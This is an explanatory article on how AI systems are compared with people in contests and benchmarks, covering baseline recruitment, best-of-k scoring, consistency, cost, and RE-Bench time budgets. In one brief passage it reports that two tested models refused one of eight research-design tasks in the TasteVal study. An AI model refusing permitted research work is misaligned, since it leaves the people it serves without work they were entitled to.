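# Comparing AI systems with people on scientific and engineering work: contests, benchmarks and human baselines

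## What a comparison with people measures

Researchers compare AI systems with people by giving both the same scientific or engineering tasks. Companies enter their systems in programming and mathematics contests, or work out where a system would have placed in a past contest. Research groups time systems against experts paid to attempt the same problems. One reason for these comparisons is that a score is hard to interpret on its own. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), gives the example of a 10% score, which readers can judge strong or poor only if they have a baseline. People then cite the comparisons as evidence that AI can do engineering or research, and do it reliably, but these claims are much broader than a score or a rank and need further evidence.

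### The parts of a comparison

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, meant to measure some ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The scorer, which turns a submission into a score, can be a test suite, some other program, a human judge or another model.

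A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks as an AI system, for comparison with the AI result. A baseliner is a person recruited by researchers to provide that measurement. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with one in 32.4% of the papers they reviewed, but those papers came from academic conferences up to 2024, so the review missed benchmarks that companies release on their own.

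In an AI system, the model is the trained program, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it can browse the web or execute code and decide its own next step. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold can make a very large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Press reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by another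 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, describes how this happened. GPT-5.6 Sol had run on the standard scaffold, so the comparable score for GPT-6 Astra was 62.7%.

### Four designs

In a live contest entry, the system receives the problems when the human competitors do, and ideally works under the same rules and faces the same scorer. Placement on a past leaderboard is a cheaper method, in which evaluators run the system on an old contest's problems and look up where its score would have fallen among the people who competed. For a commissioned baseline, researchers recruit experts to attempt the tasks under conditions the researchers choose, which gives them control over the comparison but requires paying for everybody's time. Expert grading, in which specialists read and judge the system's output, suits open-ended work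 that has no automatic scorer. In a shadow evaluation, for example, researchers who have written an unpublished paper grade an agent's answer to the question they worked on.

A contest ranks an AI system among whoever happened to enter. A commissioned baseline can give people's success rates and working times. Expert grading gives a judgement of quality that depends on the judges.

### Can it, how often, and is the work any good?

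A headline that an AI system "can solve" a class of problem may rest on quite different findings: that the system solved such a problem once, that it solves such problems on most attempts, or that competent people checked the solutions the scorer accepted and found them correct and fit to use.

A system that can usually solve a task at least once in several attempts may rarely solve it every time. Suppose a system solves a given task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$. With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, the system succeeds at least once 97% of the time and succeeds every time only 3% of the time. Best-of-k scoring, which counts only the best of $k$ attempts, reports the 97%. It also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A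 contest with an automatic scorer and free resubmission may provide that information, but an engineer with five candidate designs has to find out for herself which one works.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. One agent might solve the same half of a task set on every run, while another solves each task on half of its runs. Both average 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't rely on the second for any of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with a measure of outcome consistency. The measure is the average of $(2s-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $s$ is the share of runs on which the agent solved a given task. For each task, this value is 1 when all runs have the same outcome and 0 when they split evenly, so the first agent scores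 1 and the second scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The results show that accuracy can rise without a matching rise in consistency. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and its tasks were general assistance and simulated customer service, so it didn't measure consistency on engineering or scientific work.

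A scorer can accept work that is incorrect or unusable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real programming problems from open-source projects and scores solutions with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-generated code changes and decided whether they would accept each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

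The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each AI result as a share of that 68%, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would score 50%. Without this baseline, readers would have blamed the AI for rejections caused by the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. Only four maintainers took part and their decisions were hypothetical, but the result still shows that comparisons need a human baseline for acceptance as well as for test scores.

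To say that AI does engineering reliably is thus to claim that it succeeds on most attempts and that the work that passes is correct and usable. If an agent's code passes the tests on 60% of attempts and half of the passing code is usable, the agent delivers usable code on 30% of attempts. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to include stability when conditions change, the ability to tell when a failure is likely, and limits on the harm that failures do. These properties matter a good deal to anyone who deploys an agent, but comparisons with people seldom measure them.

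### From a score to a claim about research

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as intelligence directly and the tester must argue from answers to the trait. The same gap opens in AI evaluation. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, give the typical mismatch: the claim concerns mathematical reasoning, and the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems. A concrete case from Bean and colleagues is the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score there would not predict performance on problems with large numbers. Of the benchmark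 papers in their review, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (A check on 46 papers that reviewers coded twice showed only moderate agreement, so these percentages are approximate.)

It takes several inferences to get from a contest result to a claim about research. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, and that broader inferences need more assumptions.

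The smallest inference from a score is to ability at the task, meaning how the system would do on further problems of the same kind. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this inference is justified if the test problems played no part in building the system, are independent samples from one source, and are numerous enough. Contests have trouble meeting all three conditions, most visibly the last. A system that solves 10 of 12 problems has a success rate of 83% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Even that standard error assumes the problems were drawn at random, which is not how contest organisers choose them.

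A change of problems may affect ranks less than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, using its original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but stayed in the same order. That ranking included only machines, so we would need separate evidence to show that a model's rank among people is equally stable.

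*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) distinguishes competence at a defined task from general suitability for a job. Inferring the second from the first requires assuming that the tasks cover what the job demands, or that whoever can do the tasks can do the rest as well. Employers often assume this about human applicants without noticing. A programmer who wins contests can usually also read a vague request, ask what it means and remember the answer next week. Whether an AI system that scores well in contests can do these things too is an empirical question. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that the behaviour of AI models in tests does not match assumptions inherited from the testing of humans, in part because small, innocuous changes to a question can change a model's answer. Rabanser and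 colleagues also found that many models remain sensitive to a mere rewording of the instructions.

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) goes further and argues against using human tests on AI at all. It adopts a definition under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Nobody has shown this for a human test applied to a language model. This is a sound objection to inferring "intelligence" or "reasoning" from an exam score. It is a weaker objection to using a test only to find out whether a system can correctly solve a given kind of problem under given limits. That use doesn't assume that people and AI systems share a mental trait, and people remain the natural standard of comparison for it.

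Contest problems are verifiable tasks, meaning that an automatic scorer can decide whether an attempt succeeded. Open-ended research also involves choosing the question, the method and the standard of evidence. Inferring research ability from engineering ability therefore requires assuming either that research breaks down into verifiable tasks that somebody else has already chosen, or that the system can make those choices too. A contest provides no evidence about whether it can, because the organisers have made all the choices.

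*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that a chain of inferences can be unsupported even when each inference is well supported, because adjoining studies may differ in the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome or the period. In an invented legal example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the materials come with the question. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an application's draft memos. If the application's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both findings remain true.

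Reynolds also points to a simpler method. A firm that wants to know whether a tool works on the firm's cases can sample those cases and measure the finished work, without needing a theory of general ability. The result will be narrow, but the firm can act on it.

### "The AI beat 90% of entrants"

Suppose a company announces that its system beat 90% of entrants in a programming contest with 1,000 registrations. Before using the claim, a reader needs to know at least the following.

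- Who entered. If 400 of the registrants never submitted anything, the system finished ahead of 500 of the 600 people who competed, which is 83%. A field of students and a field of national finalists would also give the same percentage quite different meanings.
- Under which limits. People may have had five hours, one computer and no internet, while the system ran many copies in parallel or searched the web. The percentage then compares results from two different tests.
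- How many attempts the system had. A system with a 20% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. If the company counted the best of ten and each person submitted once, much of the lead may come from the counting.
- Who scored the work, and with what. The contest's own judges are one thing and the company's staff with an answer key another. Even published scorers fail: Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.
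- Whether the problems were new. If the system met the problems or their solutions in training, or found them online during the run, that is contamination, and the score may reflect recall.

Developers could publish most of this with little effort. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already calls for some of it, including how many people took part, their qualifications and the resources they had.

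Satisfactory answers on every point would establish the system's rank, but not that it usually succeeds, because a rank depends on how hard the other entrants found the problems. If 90% of entrants solved four or fewer of twelve problems, a system that solved five would rank above those entrants despite failing on seven problems.

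## Choosing and reporting the human baseline

A contest compares AI systems with whoever entered, but a researcher who commissions a human baseline has to decide whom to recruit and how, what to pay them, what to tell them and whose results to count. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, studied how well researchers make these choices. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and looked at how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people. They used this work to develop recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, which they condensed into a checklist. They then applied the checklist to 115 published baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, and concluded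 that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many tested too few people, or in effect gave the people and the AI systems different tasks. Researchers can also use the checklist before they recruit anyone, while a weak design is still easy to fix.

### Finding and preparing the people

The claim being tested should determine who is in the baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is about human ability in general, so it recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That sample would be no use for a claim about chemists. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, needed an expert baseline, so it recruited a group in which 74.4% held doctorates and matched each person's expertise to the subfields of the questions. Otherwise, a biologist's wrong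 answers about physics would have lowered the "expert" score without showing how well physicists do.

The word "human" can cover very different groups within a single paper. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a scaffold for visual reasoning in interactive environments, takes one human reference from each of four benchmarks. One is the median of first-time players from the general public, and another is the result of a single person, the novice in a pair of computer science graduate students. The other two are the median of crowdworkers who had two minutes per game and the accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

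Recruitment and screening narrow the population further. *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning over images and text, has a baseline of 575 people, most of whom answered a survey link on social media and were paid 2 dollars each for about 20 minutes. This convenience sample is cheap, but there is no way to know which population it represents. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 424 people with experience of evaluating AI through the crowdworking platform Prolific. They required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier work, paid £15 an hour, and used three attention checks to decide whose data to exclude.

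Excluding participants can change a human baseline substantially. In the human study for *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), participants either followed the instructions on every task or ignored them on every task, and the researchers excluded the second group. After the first batch, they also required a better work history, raised the pay from 5 to 10 dollars, and later moved to another platform. The resulting baseline describes people who were paying attention. This baseline is the right one for finding out whether people can do the tasks, but it would overstate the quality of work an employer gets from crowdworkers hired without screening.

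Pay affects effort, and a bonus can also affect which tasks people try. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how ARC Prize tested people on a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. Participants received 115 to 150 dollars for a 90-minute session, plus 5 dollars for each task they solved. Because their time was fixed, the bonus gave them a reason to abandon a hard puzzle for an easier one.

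People and AI systems should start with the same information. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, in this benchmark of game-like environments, both received the same opening text and list of available actions, and neither was told that it was an ARC test. Each person saw an environment once and had a single attempt. Deciding how much preparation to allow is harder for expert work, because specialists normally read up on a problem before starting. For *TasteVal*, which measured skill at designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting their results, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid each of their 24 experts to first spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. This preparation probably made the baseline harder to beat, and it is closer to how a real project begins.

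Researchers also need a rule for people who give up. The ARC-AGI-2 study counted any viewing of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who skipped a puzzle after ten seconds had failed it. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, scores a system by how many actions it needs, and the baseline for each level, according to *VISTA*, is the upper median action count among first-time players who completed that level. This excludes players who got stuck, so the baseline represents a typical successful player. Working times have the same problem, because someone who never finishes has no finishing time.

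Whatever the rule, it should also apply to the AI system. Two of the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested refused one of the eight tasks, and the researchers treated the refusals as missing data. They then rescored both the people and the models on the other seven tasks, and the results barely changed. Without that check, readers could not have known whether treating the refusals as missing data had inflated the models' scores.

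### Several baselines from one study

The ARC-AGI-2 study shows that one set of data can yield several human scores. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each new grid is a test, and some puzzles have more than one. ARC Prize tested 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at individual tests. The launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2025) and Chollet and colleagues together report five human scores from these data.

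| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts after selection of the tasks, aggregated by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual tests, aggregated over everyone |
| 62% | Successful attempts at individual tests, including those in tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | Average score of the human panel in the launch announcement, on a hidden set of 120 tasks |

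A system that scored 80% would be far above the average test-taker but well below the human panel, so its developer could truthfully cite the first comparison and a critic the second.

The 100% reflects how ARC Prize selected the tasks as much as how well people performed. According to ARC Prize's summary of the study (2025), about nine or ten people attempted each task on average, and ARC Prize excluded tasks that fewer than two of them solved within two attempts. Tasks that most people fail can still pass this filter. Suppose ten people try a task that only one person in five can solve. The probability that at least two succeed is $1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9}$, or about 62%. Tasks with several tests, which made up about a third of the candidates, also passed the initial filter more easily, because two people needed to solve only one of the tests.

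ARC-AGI-3 has a similar rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the developers revised any environment that fewer than two of about ten people could finish. ARC Prize says on this basis that people can solve 100% of the environments. In its published data for the 25 public environments, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Both numbers are correct, but only the 42% estimates how likely a member of the public is to finish an environment in one attempt.

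To its credit, ARC Prize published enough detail for readers to work this out. It also found no clear relationship between ARC-AGI-2 participants' performance and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, so the choice of population is less worrying for these puzzles than it would be for chemistry. But everyone in the study had volunteered for a puzzle session, and only 70% of those who registered turned up.

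### The average, the median, the best or the panel

An average score suits claims about how a population performs overall. It also estimates how much of the work would be correct if many people from that population did the tasks. The median better describes a typical person because a few extreme results hardly change it. For a claim that a system matches professionals in a field, the natural comparison is with the median expert, tested under conditions that give experts a reasonable chance to show what they can do.

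For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best player's number of actions to the median, because the second-best result depended partly on luck. In at least one level, players could not see the best path at the start, and an unlucky first choice could put it out of reach. Together with a change to the cap on each level's score, the new baseline raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point. A median can still be unreliable when few people finish a level. Only two of 14 players finished the public environment bp35, so a median for its last level is based on two people.

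A claim that a system exceeds what people can do should be tested against the best person. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. Their strongest model, Opus 5.5, reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over its runs against the best expert attempt. But how good the best attempt is depends on how many people the researchers recruited. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two people will on average score 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. A model that beats the best of three experts may well lose to the best of ten from the same population. The interval does not account for this, because it was calculated by resampling tasks and the runs within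 them while keeping the same experts.

A pooled panel counts a task as solved if anyone on it succeeded, which shows that the task is possible. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams on 23 hard problems for four and a half hours. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved more problems than the average team but fewer than the eight teams together. Pooling the teams' results is best-of-k scoring applied to people, so the matching AI figure would be the share of problems a system solves at least once in eight runs.

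Pooling makes less difference when everyone is good at the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI, and between them they solved every task.

### How many people

Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks had only two human attempts, and both had to succeed for the task to qualify. The resulting 100% success rate is weak evidence, because if half the population could solve the task, two people picked at random would both succeed a quarter of the time.

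An exact confidence interval makes the weakness visible. Its lower limit is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time. When all $n$ people succeed, that rate is the $p$ for which $p^n = 0.025$, so

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

Two successes out of two give a 95% interval of about 16% to 100%. Five out of five raise the lower limit to 48%, and ten out of ten raise it to 69%. It takes 36 successes without a failure to raise it above 90%. The interval can also be wide when some people fail. Six of the 12 people who tried one ARC-AGI-3 environment solved it, which gives an interval of about 21% to 79%.

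A large number of answers does not make up for a small number of people. One of the benchmarks in *VISTA* has a baseline of 16 people who each answered 388 questions, or 6,208 answers in all. A person who does well on one question is likely to do well on others, so the answers are not independent. If each person gives $m$ answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, then $N$ answers carry roughly as much information about the population as

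$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 6,208 answers are worth about 156. An interval that treats all 6,208 as independent would be far too narrow. A simple remedy is to resample whole people, with all their answers, when computing the interval, and to resample tasks too if the claim extends beyond the tasks in the test.

### When the people use AI

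Most of these baselines assume that people work without AI. Many engineers now use AI, so a baseline that forbids it may be a poor measure of their usual work. Two benchmarks from 2026 let people use AI.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a builder can make AI agents for businesses. The builder questions a simulated business user about what the agent should do, explores the company's data and tools, and submits an agent, which the benchmark scores on new cases. The seven tasks include checking supplier invoices, making slide decks and handling airline bookings. Two people who had not written the task attempted each one, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use the coding tool Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The AI result came from three successful builds per task by the same model working alone.

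Averaged over the seven tasks, the model alone scored 0.54. The weaker of the two people on each task averaged 0.49, the stronger averaged 0.66, and the average across both was 0.58. So whether the model outperformed people again depends on which human score is used. The model alone beat the average of the two people on three tasks and the stronger person on only one. With only two people per task, these counts could easily change if different people took part.

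Both sides used the same model, so this comparison comes closest to measuring what a person adds to Opus 4.8. People seem to have helped partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the requirements the simulated user withheld, while the best model in the study, working alone, drew out 65%. Some of the difference in scores may come from the scaffold. The people had Claude Code, while Opus 4.8 working alone ran in the benchmark's own scaffold under a three-hour limit. Opus 5 scored 59.1% on the benchmark's main measure in Claude Code and 44.7% in the benchmark's scaffold.

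*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day data-science contest with 17 challenges from six industries. More than 400 people registered, and 29 teams with 80 members in total made successful submissions. Teams could use any AI tool and submit up to 100 times per challenge. After the contest, the researchers ran AI systems without human help and worked out where each would have placed. The best, a data-analysis tool called MorphMind, would have come 9th of 29, and Claude Code 10th. GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that got a single prompt per challenge, would have come 14th.

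The scoring rule makes these ranks hard to interpret. In each challenge, a team that ranks $r$ among $n$ submitters receives $(n+1-r)/n$, and a team that does not submit receives 0. If all 29 teams had entered every challenge, their average overall score would have been about 0.52. The median was 0.156, so many teams must have skipped a large share of the challenges. An AI system that attempts all 17 gains on those teams just by submitting each time, which helps explain how GPT-4o reached the middle of the table with a score of 0.183. The ranks within each challenge avoid this problem, and they varied widely. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.933 on one food-production challenge and close to zero on several others.

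Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform either people or AI alone. The contest doesn't support the claim about people alone, because no group worked without AI. The best teams did score well above the AI-only entries, with 0.860 for the top team and 0.510 for MorphMind. But the teams had ten days, while MorphMind and the other agentic tools had ten minutes per challenge. The researchers also designed the challenges so that generic methods would do badly. An AI system with ten days and 100 submissions might have closed some of the gap.

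In both studies "human" means a person with an AI assistant. That is the useful comparison for an employer deciding whether to keep a person in the process, because that person would also have the AI. It cannot show how AI compares with unaided human ability. Jaffe and Sherburn separated human ability from AI help for one skill. The same AI coder programmed the experiments for their experts and for the models under test, but the experts could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. Limiting AI to part of the work is harder to enforce with remote participants. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people could consult AI tools but were told not to rely on them exclusively, so it is unclear how much of each answer was theirs. A report should therefore give the assistant's name and version, and describe what participants could use it for and how this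 was checked.

### Reporting, and the cost of large baselines

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should also state how they recruited participants and how the human test differed from the AI test. They should give a reason if they summarise the human results with something other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. Readers would then know when a chart's "human" result comes from the best expert or a pooled panel. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three. Sources can disagree even on the number of participants. ARC Prize gives 458 for its ARC-AGI-3 study, and *VISTA* gives 486.

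The main objection to demanding better baselines is the cost of experts. Jaffe and Sherburn put the cost of a run by their best model at about a thirtieth of the average for their experts. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks that each take a specialist eight hours, at 100 dollars an hour. Two people per task would cost 48,000 dollars and ten would cost 240,000, for a benchmark that may be too easy for new models within a year. If reviewers insisted on ten people per task, some research groups would publish no human baseline.

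This is a good argument against a fixed minimum number of people, but much of what goes wrong with baselines can be fixed at almost no cost, by defining an attempt in advance, choosing the comparator before seeing the results, and publishing each person's score with an interval. A small budget can also support a narrower claim. Two people per task are too few to establish the success rate on any single task, but if 60 different people make one attempt each, their average over the 30 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish people who succeed 60% of the time from a system that succeeds 90% of the time. Where even that is not feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers explain why and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

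Researchers can also spread the cost of a baseline by comparing several models with it, as long as the tasks stay secret and the conditions stay the same. This works best when the people in the baseline worked unaided. A baseline of people with AI assistants goes out of date sooner, because the same people would have better assistants a year later.

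## Matching time, attempts, tools and cost

After choosing the people, a researcher has to decide how much time, how many attempts and which tools each side gets. For one person, most of these limits are linked. An engineer who spends a working day on a problem uses eight hours by the clock and eight hours of labour, earns a day's pay, and ends with one piece of work. A thousand copies of a model running over the same day can use 8,000 hours of running time and make a thousand separate attempts. Whether the system beats the engineer can therefore depend on which of these quantities the researcher makes equal.

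### What to hold equal

Matching by clock time gives both sides the same deadline, as in live contests or other work due by a set time. This favours whoever can afford to run the most copies of an AI system, and outsiders may not see how many are running, since a results table could easily list a group of agents as one. *rTaste* (2026), a paper on the research judgement of AI agents, cites work by Hadfield and colleagues in which a lead agent coordinated several subagents in parallel. This improved results on research-style information tasks but used far more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that developers charge for.

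Matching by total working time means adding up the hours of every copy of the AI system, so ten copies that run for an hour use ten hours. This is closer to how an employer counts labour, but the same model gets more done in an hour on faster chips. Comparing hours also makes little sense unless both sides finish the work to a similar standard. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step research workflows, experts took about 39 hours to complete the tasks and AI agents took between 7 and 26. The agents' success rate was far below the experts', so somebody would have to redo much of their work, which would reduce the time saved.

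A limit on submissions controls how much each side can learn from the scorer, but not how much work it does before submitting. A person with one submission may try and discard ten ideas first, and a system may write a thousand candidate programs and submit the one that does best on its own tests. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests for scientific work, limits both by giving each model one prompt and one attempt, with no retries. It therefore warns against reading the results as the most these models could achieve with more turns.

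Equal tools are easier to arrange, at least in principle. Both sides can have the same computer, files and internet access, but they won't use them equally well for every task. A model can read a long error log in seconds, while a person may notice at a glance that a chart looks wrong. The scaffold matters too, because people have their own habits for taking notes and checking work, while a model relies entirely on its scaffold and training for these.

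Money is the most general measure because it puts multiple copies of a system, long runs and salaries in one unit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes cost in one of the capability thresholds the company monitors for safety. A model reaches that threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable total cost. Counting cost can also change how well a system scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports cybersecurity tests of the model with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computing. The model showed no higher capability with Deep Think, even with a lot of computing, and did considerably worse with it when the testers accounted for cost.

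Cost comparisons can become outdated because prices change even when the systems don't. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) gives introductory prices for Google's newest model of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, both of which will later double. A few months later, a comparison that uses the introductory prices will show half the model's actual cost.

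### RE-Bench: one comparison at three budgets

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the budget can matter. It compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, called environments because each is a working computer setup with a task and a scorer. In one environment, the competitor speeds up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model. In another, the competitor uses small training runs to predict good settings for a much larger one. Others involve fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and building a scaffold that solves programming-contest problems in Rust.

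For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per environment. They worked in the same environment and setup as the agents.

The raw scores have different units, such as seconds of running time or a model's error, so they can't be averaged directly. RE-Bench rescales them using two fixed points in each environment. The solution that competitors start from scores 0, and a strong reference solution written by a human expert scores 1. In its simplest, linear form, the normalised score is

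$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}}.$$

A competitor who makes half of the reference solution's improvement scores 0.5, and one who exceeds the full improvement scores more than 1. In eight hours, 82% of expert attempts got a non-zero score and 24% matched or exceeded the reference solution.

With a total of two hours per environment, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. These results are for models available in 2024 and no longer show what AI agents can do, but they remain the clearest example of how the winner can change with the time allowed.

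All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour scores come from a quarter of the way through a longer session. Some people had probably spent that time reading the code and planning. Experts who knew they had only two hours might have tried for a quick improvement and scored higher.

Wijk and colleagues assembled RE-Bench's 32-hour budget from separate, shorter attempts and counted the best result. For people, this means the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by different experts. *K-Bench* interprets RE-Bench as evidence that people get better returns from extra time. That is a fair description of the first eight hours, when the same people kept working. The gain between eight and 32 hours came from picking the best result from more attempts. One expert working for 32 hours might have done better or worse than the best of four.

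Researchers could split the agents' 32 hours in many ways, such as four attempts of eight hours or 16 of two. Longer attempts leave more time to build on early progress, and shorter ones give more chances of a good result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four attempts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean attempt, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. It seems reasonable to let each side use the split that suits it, as long as the researchers choose the split using other tasks. Trying several splits on the test tasks and reporting the best would give the system another hidden round of selection.

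The ratios also need care, because zero on this scale is only the starting solution's score. In an invented example, agents score 0.4 and people 0.1 at two hours, while people score 1.2 and agents 0.6 at 32 hours. The agents' score is four times the people's at two hours, and the people's score is only twice the agents' at 32 hours, but the gap at 32 hours is twice as large. A report should give the normalised scores, and a ratio only as an extra.

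### What later models score

Google DeepMind has used a modified RE-Bench to test newer models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it left out the two environments that need internet access and made up the 32 hours from 16 two-hour attempts. It ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. It used the mean instead in the environment about predicting training settings, because the agent cannot see its score there and so cannot tell which attempt is best.

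This resampling method, called bootstrapping, has a weakness when only the best score counts. If the samples are drawn with replacement, as is usual, the best of the 24 attempts appears in $1-(23/24)^{16}$, or about 49%, of them. One exceptional attempt can therefore determine much of the result, and the confidence interval can never extend above the best score observed.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on the normalised scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think averaged 1.27 in February 2026. Both averages are above the reference solution's score of 1, but that does not mean the models beat the human baseline for 32 hours. If each eight-hour expert attempt has a 24% chance of reaching the reference solution, at least one of four attempts will reach it 67% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some environments are harder than others. So people with the same total budget would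 also often reach 1.

The gain from 1.04 to 1.27 may partly reflect extra computing within the same hours. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says an earlier version uses "parallel thinking" to test multiple hypotheses at once. A budget in hours doesn't measure this parallel work, so two models with the same budget can use very different amounts of computing.

One environment also shows how much a normalised score depends on the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the baseline score, which fits the ratio of the two running times. The linear formula above would give 1.23, or 1.60 if applied to the logarithms of the times. An average over five environments can therefore change noticeably depending on which of these three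 calculations the researchers use.

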